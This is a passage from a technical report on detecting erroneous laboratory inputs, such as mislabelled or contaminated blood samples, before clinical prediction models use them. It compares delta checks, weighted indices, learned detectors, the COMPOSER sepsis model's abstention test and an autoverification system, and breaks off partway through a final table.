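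Delta checks also performed poorly in children. *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children* (Tan, Markus and colleagues, 2020) reshuffled paired results for 57 laboratory tests and searched for the most accurate limit for each test. Even at those limits, accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.81. Guessing would score 0.50 if half the pairs were swapped.

### Why most flags are false

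Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability, gives the share of flags that are real at any error rate. Call the share of wrong samples *p*. The wrong samples that the check flags make up a share of sensitivity × *p* of all samples. The correct samples that it flags make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). Positive predictive value is the first of these divided by the sum of both:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

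In a batch of 100,000 samples of which 100 are mislabelled, a check with 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity, far better than any in the Calgary table, would flag 80 of the mislabelled samples. It would also flag 4% of the 99,900 correct samples, or 3,996. About 2% of the 4,076 flagged samples would therefore be mislabelled. The next table shows the same calculation for other error rates.

| Share of samples that are wrong | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
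|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,500 | 23 | 3,999 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 3,996 | 2% |
| 0.8% | 640 | 3,968 | 14% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 3,920 | 29% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 3,800 | 51% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, because nearly all samples are correct in every row. The first two rows use published rates for mislabelled tubes. Some estimates are higher, and Sürmeli and colleagues cite one of 4.32 per 1,000 that includes undetected cases. At that rate, about 8% of flags would be real errors. The 0.8% row matches the rate of wrong body weights in Chen's study, and the 2% row roughly matches the rate at which Maucione and colleagues found infusion fluid in inpatient blood counts. People checking flags from an equally accurate rule would therefore waste a much smaller share of their time on weights or diluted samples than on mislabelled tubes.

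A quicker way to get the same answers is to divide sensitivity by the false-alarm rate, here 80% by 4%, which gives 20. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by that number, so odds of 1 to 999 become 20 to 999, or about 2%. For half the flags to be real, the multiplier would have to be 999, which at 80% sensitivity requires a specificity of about 99.92%. Even the learned detectors that came later have this problem. Farrell (2023), in *A machine learning model for the routine detection of wrong blood*, puts the real rate of mislabelling at about 0.03%. At that rate, a model with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a predictive value of only 3%.

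Ovens and Naugler concluded that predictive values become negligible at realistic error rates, but their published figures are too high. They give 58% for the "best" check when 1% of samples are mislabelled and 12% when 0.1% are. These figures combine the 82.8% sensitivity of the tight creatinine check with the 99.4% specificity of a sodium check that found 2.8% of the swaps, and no single check had both. When 0.1% of samples are mislabelled, the tight creatinine check's own specificity gives a predictive value of less than 0.2%, and the highest value for any check they tested is about 1.2%, for a 50% change in creatinine.

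### Eleven tests at once

G2 Intelligence's *AI May Cut 'Wrong Blood in Tube' Errors* (2018) summarises Matthew Rosenbaum and Jason Baron's attempt to do better by using many tests together. They paired each set of results for 11 common chemistry tests with the patient's previous set and simulated mislabelling in some of the pairs. They trained five kinds of model on 10,799 blood collections and tested them on another 9,839. The best was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of examples. It used the current values and the size of each change.

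The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97, so it would rank a random mislabelled sample as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one 97% of the time. The best single tests, urea nitrogen and creatinine, both had an AUC of 0.84. At 80% sensitivity, the model had a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% for creatinine alone. It therefore raised less than a sixth as many false alarms while finding the same number of errors.

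The reported predictive value was 52%. With 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity, Bayes' rule gives that value only if about 5% of samples are mislabelled, which is fifty times the rate of 1 in 1,000 that Rosenbaum used to illustrate the problem. At 1 in 1,000, the predictive value is about 2%.

Rosenbaum and Baron also ran the model on live results, where it flagged 217 samples. Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria (2024), in *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)*, report that the two researchers read the records of 23 of the patients flagged and could explain most of the flags by patient factors such as dialysis. With a predictive value of 52%, about 12 of the 23 should have been real errors. Rosenbaum and Baron still argued for the model because it would give staff fewer flagged samples to review than the laboratory's standard delta checks.

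Ovens and Naugler had found in preliminary analyses that combining delta checks added little to the sensitivity of creatinine alone. The support vector machine's results may differ because it had 11 tests and could use the size of every change. Four of the five Calgary tests were salts that the body regulates tightly, and a delta check reduces each change to a pass or a fail.

### Contamination and real change

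Defenders of the delta check reply that it shouldn't be judged by how well it catches mislabelling. Kampfrath writes that wristbands and barcodes have made mislabelled tubes much rarer, and that most correct flags now come from infusion fluid, the wrong type of tube or too little blood. Hong and colleagues think the check is now more useful for noticing changes in a patient's condition.

Older studies suggested that specimen errors account for a small share of the check's flags. According to teaching slides from ARUP, a laboratory in Utah, 0.4 to 6% of flags reveal a true specimen error and more than 75% reflect real changes in the patient. Slides from MedTraining attribute the specimen-error figure to papers published in 1990 and 1998.

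The largest recent count, from the survey of 49 laboratories, is similar. *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017) covers 6,541 flags from 4,505 testing episodes. Staff traced 12 episodes (0.3%) to mislabelling, 77 to interference from substances in the sample, 62 to contamination, 51 to clotting and 32 to other problems. Altogether, about 5% of episodes involved a testing problem, roughly 20 times the share due to mislabelling. Physiological change accounted for 1,472 episodes, treatment for 1,318 and transfusion for 846. If no episode was counted twice, about four in five episodes reflected a real change in the patient. Laboratories did not investigate every flag, so the totals may miss some errors.

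The defenders are right about contamination, which is common enough for a decent check to find without overwhelming staff with false alarms. One machine-learning detector reached a predictive value of 78% for infusion fluid, according to CLN's *The Sample*. Their argument that checks also catch real changes in a patient is weaker when the check protects an AI model. A doctor may want an alert that potassium has jumped, but if the jump is real, the model's input is correct and the flag is a false alarm.

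The best test to check depends on the error. Ford reports that 14% of investigated potassium flags revealed a testing problem, compared with 2.5% of creatinine flags. The Calgary simulation ranked creatinine above potassium, but it contained only swapped patients, whereas most problems in the survey had causes such as damaged red cells and infusion fluid. In the Barcelona data, potassium also did better on errors from intravenous treatment, catching 21 of 30 compared with 15 of 31 for creatinine, while creatinine caught 10 of 12 mislabelled samples and potassium caught 6 of 12.

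Defenders also argue that a few well-chosen tests do much better than many. One way to choose them is by their index of individuality. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian recommendations, defines this as within-person variation divided by the variation between people. When the index is low, a person's results stay close together while other people's differ, so a sample from the wrong person should be easier to notice. Mean corpuscular volume, the average size of red blood cells, has a low index, and 45 of the 49 surveyed laboratories checked it. Sürmeli and colleagues tested a model on data in which they had swapped about half the pairs. Using only the change in mean corpuscular volume, the model found 74.5% of the swaps, and their figures imply a specificity of about 92%. Later Croatian guidance, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, limits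 delta checks to frequently ordered tests with a low index.

Other findings go against this advice. Tan and colleagues found that the index poorly predicted the accuracy of delta checks in children. Schifman and colleagues found that laboratories that checked more tests detected more problems. Each extra test is another chance to catch an error, but also another chance for a correct sample to trigger a false alarm.

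Rheem and Lee found a way to use many tests without accepting all their false alarms. They applied ordinary delta checks to eight tests and counted how many failed in each sample. With 100 correct pairs and 9,900 artificial mix-ups, they got these results:

| Failed tests needed for a flag | Mix-ups found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 96.6% | 51% |
| 2 or more | 86.5% | 27% |
| 3 or more | 68.2% | 14% |
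| 4 or more | 45.3% | 3% |
| 5 or more | 22.3% | 1% |

They recommended four, or three for a laboratory with staff to spare. The 3% figure is based on only three samples, but the same rule flagged 2.7% of 480 real pairs, which suggests the figure is about right. The survey also found more problems in episodes where several tests had failed.

Combining values can reduce flags while finding more errors. CAP Today describes a "logical" delta check for blood counts, developed by Miller, that flagged 2% of eligible results, a third as many as a check on red-cell size. The logical check and a related check together found 20 presumed or confirmed mislabellings, only half of which the red-cell check had found.

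### Starting from the staff

It is sensible to start with the number of flags staff can review in a day, which is usually easier to establish than the error rate. Suppose a laboratory receives 2,000 samples a day from patients with earlier results. Two of those samples are mislabelled, and staff can review 40 flags a day. The table applies the published accuracy figures to this laboratory. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different hospitals and simulations.

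| Check | False alarms per day | Mislabelled samples found per day | False alarms per mislabelled sample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium, change of 1.4 mmol/L | 30 | 0.2 | about 150 |
| Creatinine, change of 50% | 44 | 0.5 | about 85 |
| Four of eight tests | 60 | 0.9 | about 65 |
| Rosenbaum and Baron's model | 80 | 1.6 | 50 |
| Creatinine, tight limit on daily change | 999 | 1.7 | about 600 |

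Only the potassium check fits within 40 flags, and it finds one mislabelled sample every five days. The creatinine check nearly fits and finds one every two days. The checks in the last two rows find almost the same number of errors, but the creatinine check raises more than twelve times as many false alarms.

To set the limit, the laboratory can export several months of past results, pair each with the one before, and rank the changes by size. Forty flags among 2,000 samples is 2%, so the laboratory sets the limit at the value that 2% of past changes exceed. Kidney wards need their own ranking. The 2% has to cover all the tests the laboratory checks, combined. The median laboratory in the survey checked 15, and if each test flagged 1% of samples independently, about 14% of samples would carry a flag, or 280 a day. Real flag rates vary widely. The median surveyed laboratory had 3 flags per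 1,000 tests, while Hong and colleagues counted 39 per 1,000 among their inpatients and judged that too many.

Next, the laboratory can swap some patients' results in the same data to measure sensitivity at the chosen limit, then use Bayes' rule with a low and a high estimate of the error rate to predict how many flags will be real. If too few will be, tightening the limit seldom helps. In Calgary, changing the potassium limit from 1.4 mmol/L to 20% less than doubled sensitivity, from 10.2% to 18.6%, but more than quadrupled false alarms, from 1.5% to 6.4% of correct results. The same staff would be better used checking flags from a different test, or from a rule that requires several tests to fail.

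Farrell's team used a weekly quota, sending the five blood counts that their model rated most suspicious for blood-group and red-cell typing. More than 10% proved to be mislabelled, and the team found such errors at six times the rate of standard procedures. But a weekly ranking finds errors only after the laboratory has reported the results, so the team also worked out fixed thresholds for use in real time, which a check in front of a live AI model needs too. One threshold flags 4 samples in 10,000, which would be less than one a day in the laboratory with 2,000 samples, and has a predictive value of 60%. Farrell cautions that the thresholds are based on a small amount of data.

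## When to use a learned check instead of a fixed rule

A learned check, such as Farrell's blood-count model, is a model trained on good and bad inputs that scores each new input. Its main advantage over a fixed rule is that it can assess whether values that are each normal alone are plausible together.

Suppose a trace of potassium EDTA gets into a blood sample, raising potassium from 4.1 to 4.9 mmol/L and lowering calcium from 2.50 to 2.25 mmol/L. All four values are normal, and either change could easily happen in a hospital patient. But together the changes match the effect of EDTA, so they deserve more suspicion than either alone. A person could write a rule for this pair, but a blood count with nine values has 36 pairs and 84 sets of three, and each would need its own limits. A learned check sets these limits from data. Sürmeli and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the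 votes of many decision trees, and describe its boundaries as complex delta-check rules covering several tests at once.

A learned check can release far more results than fixed rules. Lorde and colleagues describe Wang's autoverification model for chemistry results, which released 87 to 94% of samples in each half-hour, compared with 50 to 65% under the laboratory's rules. The model missed 0.4% of the results that three laboratory doctors had judged invalid.

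### A formula in between

A laboratory can also combine many tests without training a model. Yamashita, Ichihara and Miyamoto (2013), in *A novel weighted cumulative delta-check method*, put every result on a common scale, on which the normal range runs from −1.96 to +1.96. They then averaged the changes since the patient's last sample, giving more weight to tests that vary little within one person:

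index = sum of (weight × size of change) ÷ sum of weights, where weight = 1 ÷ SD²

SD is the typical spread of a test's changes within one patient. In men it was 0.21 for mean corpuscular volume (red-cell size) and 1.03 for potassium, so a change in red-cell size counts about 24 times as much as an equal change in potassium. With these two tests, a change of 2 in potassium and 0.2 in red-cell size gives an index of 0.27. A change of 0.2 in potassium and 2 in red-cell size gives 1.93, which suggests that the blood came from someone else. With ten or more tests, the index separated simulated mix-ups from correct pairs with an AUC of about 0.98.

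Mitani and colleagues, whose results Lorde and colleagues summarise, compared this index with ordinary delta checks and with a learned model built from decision trees. The delta checks had an AUC of 0.938 and a predictive value of 0.4%, the index 0.982 and 2%, and the learned model 0.998 and 44%. When errors are rare, nearly all flags come from the few correct samples with the most suspicious scores, so a small gain in AUC can remove most of the false alarms. But Mitani's model needed at least 11 tests and three earlier samples from the same patient, which many patients lack. The gap between a learned model and the index was also smaller on blood counts from a second laboratory, where Zhou and colleagues' neural network was right 93.1% of the time and a revised index 90.9%.

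Simple models may be enough to beat people. For *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021), Farrell swapped half the samples in a set of chemistry results and asked 50 laboratory staff to find them. The staff were right 77.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for a simple decision tree, which a technician could follow by hand, and 92.1% for a neural network.

### What a second model costs

When a delta check flags a result, the technician can see exactly which change triggered it, but many learned checks give only a probability. Lorde and colleagues warn that staff who cannot follow such a model's reasoning may not notice when it goes wrong. Some newer models list how much each value contributed to the score, which helps a technician decide what to look at first but doesn't prove that the flag is right.

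Missing values cause more trouble for a learned check than for a set of separate rules. If a doctor orders only a potassium test, a potassium rule still works, but a model that uses 11 test results may not run. Farrell considered earlier models for detecting mislabelled samples unsuitable for routine use partly for this reason. Engineers can fill the gaps with averages or train a model that accepts them, but either approach needs its own testing. A new analyser or a change in the patient population can also make the training data out of date, and engineers then have to retrain and retest the model.

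A learned check can also pick up the wrong pattern. MLO's *Could machine learning be used as a diagnostic aid?* describes a model for diagnosing a rare hormone-producing tumour. Koo, one of the model's developers, found that much of its apparent improvement came from data on which follow-up tests doctors had ordered. Doctors tend to order these tests when they already suspect the tumour. A specimen check trained on incomplete records could also depend on ordering habits, so it would look accurate in the hospital that supplied the data and fail when those habits changed.

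Sometimes the training labels themselves come from fixed rules. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) used predefined criteria to label 63,201 blood counts as fit for automatic release or needing review, then trained models on those labels. A high score against such labels mostly means that the model has copied the criteria, and a laboratory that already has the criteria could run them directly.

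Lorde and colleagues cite an international working group on machine learning in laboratories, which advises considering whether rules would solve a problem better before introducing a model.

### Half the samples swapped

Most learned specimen checks look for mislabelled tubes, and researchers have tested nearly all of them on artificial errors. Sürmeli and colleagues, for example, started with 799,721 samples from a German hospital and removed incomplete blood counts, samples taken within 90 days of a transfusion, and patients with only one sample. They paired each remaining sample with the patient's previous one, if it was less than 30 days old, then swapped results between patients on the same ward on the same day until about half the pairs were wrong.

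The team trained models on every possible combination of the nine blood-count values. They judged them by the F1 score, a type of average of sensitivity and predictive value that is high only when both are high. Their summary gives an F1 above 90% for three values, though their tables put the best set of three at 89.6 to 89.8%. The tables also estimate the predictive value if only 0.5% of samples were mislabelled:

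| Values used | F1 score | Predictive value when the model finds 80% of swaps | Predictive value when it finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7% | 4.9% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 8.8% | 23.5% |
| 6 | 92.8% | 19.3% | 32.8% |
| 9 | 92.8% | 17.3% | 34.2% |

Using nine values instead of three raises the F1 score by only three points, but it doubles the share of flags that mark real errors at 80% sensitivity. The difference between six and nine values is well within the margin of error. Even the best of these models would raise about four false alarms for each real error at that sensitivity, which Sürmeli and colleagues say may not be good enough for a clinical laboratory. An error rate of 0.5% is also high compared with most published estimates.

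Some of those false alarms may be real errors. The team assumed that the hospital's original data contained no mislabelled samples, but cited an estimate that laboratories miss about 3 in 1,000. At 50% sensitivity, the model with nine values flags about 0.5% of supposedly correct samples. If the estimate holds for this hospital and the model also finds half of the real errors, roughly a third of those flags would be mislabelled samples that nobody had noticed.

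A live check would also be used on patients whom the study left out. About a third of the samples left after filtering had no previous sample from the past month, and transfused patients are common in hospitals.

### Realistic error rates and real errors

Graham and colleagues, at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, trained their model on data in which half the samples were swapped, then tested it on data with far fewer swaps. Its accuracy on the balanced data was about 97%. At the lower error rate, according to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, its predictive value for blood counts that listed white cells by type ranged from 0.01 to 0.67, depending on the threshold score for flagging a sample. A laboratory that buys such a model must therefore also choose a threshold, and an accuracy figure is a poor guide to how reliable the flags will be.

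Graham chose the threshold by asking clinicians how often an alert would have to be right, and they said about 20%. In Clinical Chemistry Podcast's *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* (2025), he says the model reached this level while missing very few swaps, or none. But a test set with a realistic error rate contains few swaps, so missing none is weaker evidence than it sounds.

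The hospital could also test the model on real errors, because its staff had started scanning barcodes on both the patient and the tube several years earlier. Graham's colleague Stephen Master reports that the model flagged samples from before the change at roughly the published rate of mislabelling, and later samples at a significantly lower rate. Barcodes prevent mislabelling but don't reduce false alarms, so most of the earlier flags were probably correct. The comparison doesn't show how many mislabelled tubes the model missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

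Farrell's weekly retesting of the most suspicious samples is stronger evidence. Over 22 weeks, 38,187 blood counts passed the laboratory's routine checks, and blood typing 110 of these samples revealed 12 mislabelled tubes. Some of the other 98 could also have been mislabelled, since two patients can share a blood type.

Tortosa-Carreres and colleagues tested their model on equal numbers of real and simulated mislabelling errors. The model flagged at least 90% of the errors and passed 98 to 99% of the correct samples, both at the team's own hospital and in two outside groups of patients. In the outside groups, 5% of the samples were mislabelled, far more than a laboratory would normally see.

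Swapped samples are harder to detect with tumour markers, the blood proteins doctors use to follow cancers, because each check relies on a single marker. *Machine learning-based delta check method for detecting misidentification errors* (Seok, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.79 to 0.84 across five markers. Its random forest did no better than the reference change value, which needs no training. Seok's group later trained models on 397,751 results and tested them on 215,339 from three other laboratories. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that neural networks and boosted trees beat the conventional delta checks there, but by amounts that varied between markers and laboratories. The swaps in these tests were also simulated.

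### A sepsis model that can abstain

Each of these checks looks for a particular kind of error. A broader check tests whether an input resembles the model's training data, and the model abstains if it doesn't. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model with such a test built in. Every hour, COMPOSER estimates whether a patient in intensive care or an emergency department will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, 4 to 48 hours later. The team trained and tested it on 515,720 patient records from two American university hospital systems.

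COMPOSER has three modules. The first reduces the influence of old measurements by multiplying each one by a weight:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α² × hours since measurement ÷ 24)))

A fresh value has a weight of 1. α starts at 1, which gives a day-old measurement a weight of 0.54 and a two-day-old one 0.24. Training then adjusts α separately for each measurement. The software has already centred every measurement on its average, so an ageing value moves towards that average and eventually has almost no effect. A small neural network then compresses the patient's data into 40 numbers.

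The second module is the input check. It uses a conformal test, a statistical method that compares a new case with stored examples. Suppose there are 999 stored cases. For each of them, and for the new patient, the software calculates how little the 40 numbers resemble everyone else's. If 12 stored cases are at least as unusual as the new one, the standard test counts those 12 and the new case itself:

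(12 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.013

This is below 0.05, so a test at the 5% level rejects the new case. If the new patient came from the same population as the stored cases, every rank from most to least unusual would be equally likely, so the test would reject such patients at most 5% of the time. COMPOSER's published formula leaves out the new case and gives 12 ÷ 999, or 0.012, but leaving it out makes little difference with so many examples.

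COMPOSER stores two sets of data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it, and rejects a case only if the case fails against both. A patient who scores 0.013 against the first set and 0.20 against the second would go on to the third module, another neural network, which calculates the risk of sepsis. COMPOSER gives no prediction for a rejected case and labels that hour "indeterminate".

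Overall, the check set aside about 20% of the hourly windows from patients without sepsis and 8% from patients with it. Both figures are above 5%, even though many of the patients came from the hospital that supplied the training data. One likely reason is that the team selected the stored examples by how much data was missing and how well the model predicted them, rather than at random, so an ordinary patient with several missing tests could look unusual. The 5% guarantee does not hold for sets chosen this way.

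In the typical group of patients, COMPOSER abstained on every septic window for only 1.1% of those with sepsis.

### How much of the gain came from the input check

At the second hospital system, COMPOSER raised 85% fewer false alarms in intensive care than a plain neural network with the same number of inputs, and 78% fewer in the emergency department. In a 20-bed intensive care unit, this would cut false alarms from about six an hour to fewer than one.

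The plain network lacked both the input check and the module that discounts old measurements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the check. Abstention could explain most of the reduction only if COMPOSER mainly abstained in hours when the plain network would have raised a false alarm. Running COMPOSER without the conformal test would settle this, but the main article reports no such run.

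The reported predictive values are also hard to reconcile with the 85% fall in false alarms. In intensive care at the second hospital system, 24.3% of COMPOSER's alarms were right, compared with 23.0% for the plain network. If false alarms fell by 85% and the predictive value barely changed, correct alarms must have fallen by a similar proportion, which does not fit COMPOSER's sensitivity of about 79%. The plain network's 23.0% does not fit its other results either. With a specificity of 67% and about 3% of hourly windows septic, no more than about 9% of its alarms could have been right, even if it had caught every septic window. The published figures are probably not all based on the same way of counting alarms, so the 85% is a less certain measure of benefit than it appears.

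Shashikumar and colleagues leave open what a clinician should do with an "indeterminate" result. They suggest separating cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that a clinician might order new blood tests for a patient with few recent results. They also suggest reviewing the prediction model if the weekly share of indeterminate cases rises. Without such guidance, an indeterminate result may have the same effect as a low score, because neither triggers an alarm.

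### Unfamiliar and wrong

Like a range rule, a conformal test can reject a correct reading from a rare patient and accept a wrong one that looks ordinary, such as a result from a mislabelled tube. COMPOSER's measure of resemblance also depends only on the proportions between the 40 numbers, so an error that doubled all 40 would leave the score unchanged. Shashikumar and colleagues designed the test partly to catch erroneous data, but the main article describes no experiment with planted errors, so the test's sensitivity to them is unknown.

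Samples contaminated with infusion fluid provide a more direct test of whether unfamiliar laboratory results reveal errors. Lorde and colleagues describe a method by Spies that groups similar chemistry results without being told which are wrong. The team tested it on roughly 900,000 inpatient samples, treating the laboratory staff's verdict as correct and asking an expert to settle disagreements. It scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that combines sensitivity and predictive value across all thresholds. But *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025) reports that this method missed mild contamination that was still large enough to matter. The paper's newer method combines models trained on real and simulated contamination, including separate models for particular fluids. At the institution where it was developed, it found 85.8% of contaminated samples and let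 through 99.3% of correct ones.

At an outside institution, the newer approach found every contaminated sample, but the share of uncontaminated samples it flagged rose from 0.7% to 2%. The published figures imply that about two-thirds of its flags were correct at its home institution but only about 15% at the outside one, partly because contamination was rarer there. *임상화학검사 불필요 재검 판변을 위한 인공지능 모델 개발 및 다기관 외부 검증* (김, 2026) describes a Korean model that screens chemistry results for possible errors to avoid needless retests. The model's accuracy was 0.925 at the hospital that developed it and 0.768 at two others. A hospital should therefore treat another institution's results as a reason to try a learned check, and measure the false alarms on its own data before using it.

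### Rule, learned check or both

A fixed rule is usually the better choice when a person can state the error as a simple condition, such as a potassium of 41 mmol/L, a missing unit or a body-mass index that has quadrupled in two years. A rule needs no training examples, so it works from the first day, and staff can see why it flagged an input.

A learned check makes sense for errors that show up only across several values, such as dilution or mislabelling. Most patients must have those values on record for it to work, and usually an earlier set as well. The hospital also needs enough of its own data to plant errors in at a realistic rate, and someone to retrain and retest the model. The hospital should compare the learned check with the weighted index at the same number of flags per day. If the learned check finds few extra errors, the index is the better choice because it is easier to explain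 and maintain.

When both checks are worth using, the rules should run first. They can remove impossible values that would distort the learned score, and they also cover patients who have too few results for the model. The learned check then has to find enough errors among the inputs that passed the rules to justify its use, as Farrell's did by finding errors in 12 of 38,187 tubes.

A test for unfamiliar input is useful when a hospital is unsure whether its prediction model works for a certain kind of patient, for example after opening a new ward. It can run alongside a fixed rule or a learned check but cannot replace either, because a potassium of 4.9 is a familiar value even when it is wrong.

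## Deciding what happens to a flagged input

A rule or a learned check may flag a potassium of 6.8 mmol/L in the input to the model that predicts which ward patients are about to deteriorate. The table lists the main ways to respond.

| Response | What happens to the potassium | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for a person | A technician reviews it before the model uses it | The decision can wait, and the reviewer can find something out | Delay, or a queue nobody clears |
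| Ask for a new measurement | A nurse draws another sample | The patient is still there and the sample is suspect | Delay and a second needle |
| Warn and continue | The model uses it, and its score carries a warning | Waiting would do more harm than a somewhat wrong score | Staff ignore the warning |
| Use a fallback value | The model uses the last accepted result or a default | The decision cannot wait and the quantity changes slowly | The old value hides a real change |
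| Abstain | The model gives no score for this patient | Staff can manage without the score | A missing score passes for a low one |
| Stop the system | The model gives no scores for anyone | Many inputs are wrong at once, or acting on one could do grave harm | Every patient loses the service |

Some of these responses take too long for some systems. A flight computer needs new readings many times a second, so a person can't review a flagged one, and the computer has to fall back on an older value or another sensor. When a hospital model scores patients every hour, a technician has time to look at a flagged result. Stopping is an option only if the system can stop safely, which the Schiaparelli lander could not do during its descent to Mars.

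Delay is most dangerous for the values that look most suspicious. A potassium reading of 7.5 mmol/L may come from a damaged sample or from a patient whose heart could stop, and holding the result for an hour delays that patient's treatment by an hour. A hold on a dangerous value therefore needs a deadline and an immediate call to the ward to report the value and explain that the laboratory is still checking it.

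Holding an input is also pointless if the reviewer can't act on it. Titus (2022) reports a talk by Darci Block, co-director of the Mayo Clinic's central laboratory, which tests about 8,000 specimens a day. The laboratory prefers to hold results that a technologist can act on, for example by looking for a clot or repeating the test. It also holds as little as it can. If red cells have burst in a sample, the software holds the potassium result, releases the rest of the panel and requests a new sample for potassium alone. Similarly, an AI model trained to accept missing values can run on the other inputs while the potassium result is on hold.

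Block's team looked for repeat measurements it could avoid. Burst red cells raise the result for AST, a liver enzyme, and the laboratory was rejecting 8.1% of AST samples for this reason. The false increase matters less when the true AST is high, so the team accepted samples with more burst cells at higher AST concentrations. Rejections fell to 1.5%, which avoided 708 repeat samples in about a year.

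Asking the user to confirm a value is easiest at the moment of entry. A nurse who types 154 kg for a patient who weighed 70 kg last month is probably still standing by the scale. A soft limit, which the user can override, delays that nurse by a few seconds. A height of 6.2 cm should trigger a hard limit, which no user can override, because no correct entry could be that low. Soft limits work only while users read the warnings, and people who see many false alarms tend to click past them.

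### One result through the chain

Autoverification is the best-documented form of holding. *Development and assessment of autoverification system for routine coagulation assays* (Limpornpugdee, Tanticharoenkarn and colleagues) describes a system at a 1,500-bed hospital in Bangkok. It handles two tests, prothrombin time (PT) and activated partial thromboplastin time (APTT), which measure how many seconds a sample takes to clot.

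Suppose a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, has a PT of 24 seconds and an APTT of 31. Last month the results were 22 and 29. The software applies its rules in this order:

| Check | The software holds the result if | This patient's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | The analyser has not passed its control tests | Passed |
| Sample quality | The sample is haemolysed, jaundiced or fatty, or the tube is less than 90% full | Clear and full |
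| Instrument flags and format | The clotting curve has an odd shape, or the result is not a number | Normal curve |
| Repeats | Staff have already rerun the sample | First run |
| Critical values | PT is below 10 or above 37 seconds, or APTT is below 21 or above 100 | 24 and 31 |
| Delta check | PT has changed by more than 40%, or APTT by more than 20%, within 90 days | Up 9% and 7% |
| Range, for patients with no recent result | PT is outside 10.3–20.9 seconds, or APTT is outside 21.4–32.4 | Does not apply |
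| Agreement between tests | APTT is above 90 seconds with a normal PT, or red cells fill more than 55% of the blood | Neither |

The result passes every check, so the software releases it and no technician sees it. A PT of 24 seconds is nearly twice the upper end of normal, but it fits the patient's history. If this had been the patient's first test, the range rule would have held it. The software would also have held it if the previous PT had been 12, even though starting warfarin could explain the rise.

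The later rules depend on the early ones. If the analyser has failed its control tests, comparing today's result with last month's is uninformative. A half-full tube can also give a falsely long clotting time, because the tube contains a fixed amount of citrate to stop the blood clotting, which is too much for the smaller volume of blood. The agreement rule checks for a more specific fault, because a very long APTT with a normal PT suggests that heparin, a drug that also slows clotting, has got into the sample.

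The team set the range rule's limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the hospital's own results, widening them where necessary to include the normal range. In a simulation, 90.7% of PT results fell inside these limits, compared with 67.6% for the normal range alone, and the error rate was the same.

### What the Bangkok system released

From 20 March 2024, when it went live, to the end of August, the system released 100,688 of 159,183 results (63.3%) without human review. The share was 69.2% for outpatients and 56.3% for inpatients, who are sicker. Other laboratories release a larger share automatically. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* gives a usual range from just over 75% up to 95%, though 95% is rare, and *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports 75.2% of 57,488 specimens.

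Underfilled tubes account for much of the difference. In October 2024 the Bangkok software held 4,637 of 12,971 results, and 2,784 of those broke the volume rule. Limpornpugdee and colleagues think the analyser reports samples as short too readily, but they consider better blood collection more practical than modifying the equipment.

The median time from receiving a sample to validating its result fell from 52 to 47 minutes overall. It fell by 18 minutes for outpatients and 4 minutes for inpatients. These are before-and-after figures, so other changes in the laboratory may have contributed.

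For October 2024 the team reports a sensitivity of 93.0% and a specificity of 65.0%, so the software released 7% of the results that needed review. The paper also gives a false-negative rate of 0.1%, which is lower because it counts the same kind of error as a share of all results. About 12 wrong releases would fit both figures, since 12 is 7% of the roughly 170 results that needed review and 0.1% of the 12,971 tested.

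If about 170 results needed review and the software caught 160 of them, then only about 3% of its 4,637 holds were necessary. The paper gives this share, the positive predictive value, as 59.7%. Bayes' rule produces that number if 36% of all results needed review, but 36% is the share that the software held, so the calculation seems to have used the wrong percentage. Counts from an earlier trial support the lower estimate. In October 2023 the software marked 3,681 results for review, and 419 (11%) needed it.

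All the wrongly released results came from samples with partial clots, which the analyser could not detect. In 16 such cases from the trial, staff had found the clots through blood-count samples taken at the same time, and the team compared each clotted sample with a fresh one. The average APTT error was 12.6%, just within the 13.1% that ordinary variation could explain, and Limpornpugdee and colleagues conclude that the errors had no clinical significance. But 10 of the 16 APTT results were off by more than 13.1%. One was 20.4 seconds, compared with 26.8 for the fresh sample. Follow-up found no harm to patients and no changes in treatment.

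The true number of wrong releases is probably higher. Only about half of the clotting tests came with a blood count, so clots in the other half were less likely to be noticed.

Tighter limits did not help, because a partly clotted sample often gives a normal result. The team instead linked the two tests, so that when the blood-count analyser finds a clot, the clotting laboratory now gets an alert to hold that patient's result. This cut the number of wrongly released results from 23 to 12.

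### Two errors that need two numbers

Overall accuracy is as poor a measure here as it was for the infusion-fluid model. The Bangkok system was right about 65% of the time in October 2024. Releasing every result that month would have been right 98.7% of the time, but would have sent doctors about 160 more bad results than the system did.

Wrong releases and needless holds harm different people. A wrong release can lead a doctor to give the wrong treatment, whereas a needless hold takes up a technician's time and delays a correct result. A hospital can decide how many needless holds it will accept to prevent one wrong release only if it knows both numbers. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol's blood-count study allows that comparison. Applied to its 12,641 test samples, the published rates give roughly these counts:

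| System | Wrong releases | Needless holds |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's fixed rules | 430 | 4,760 |
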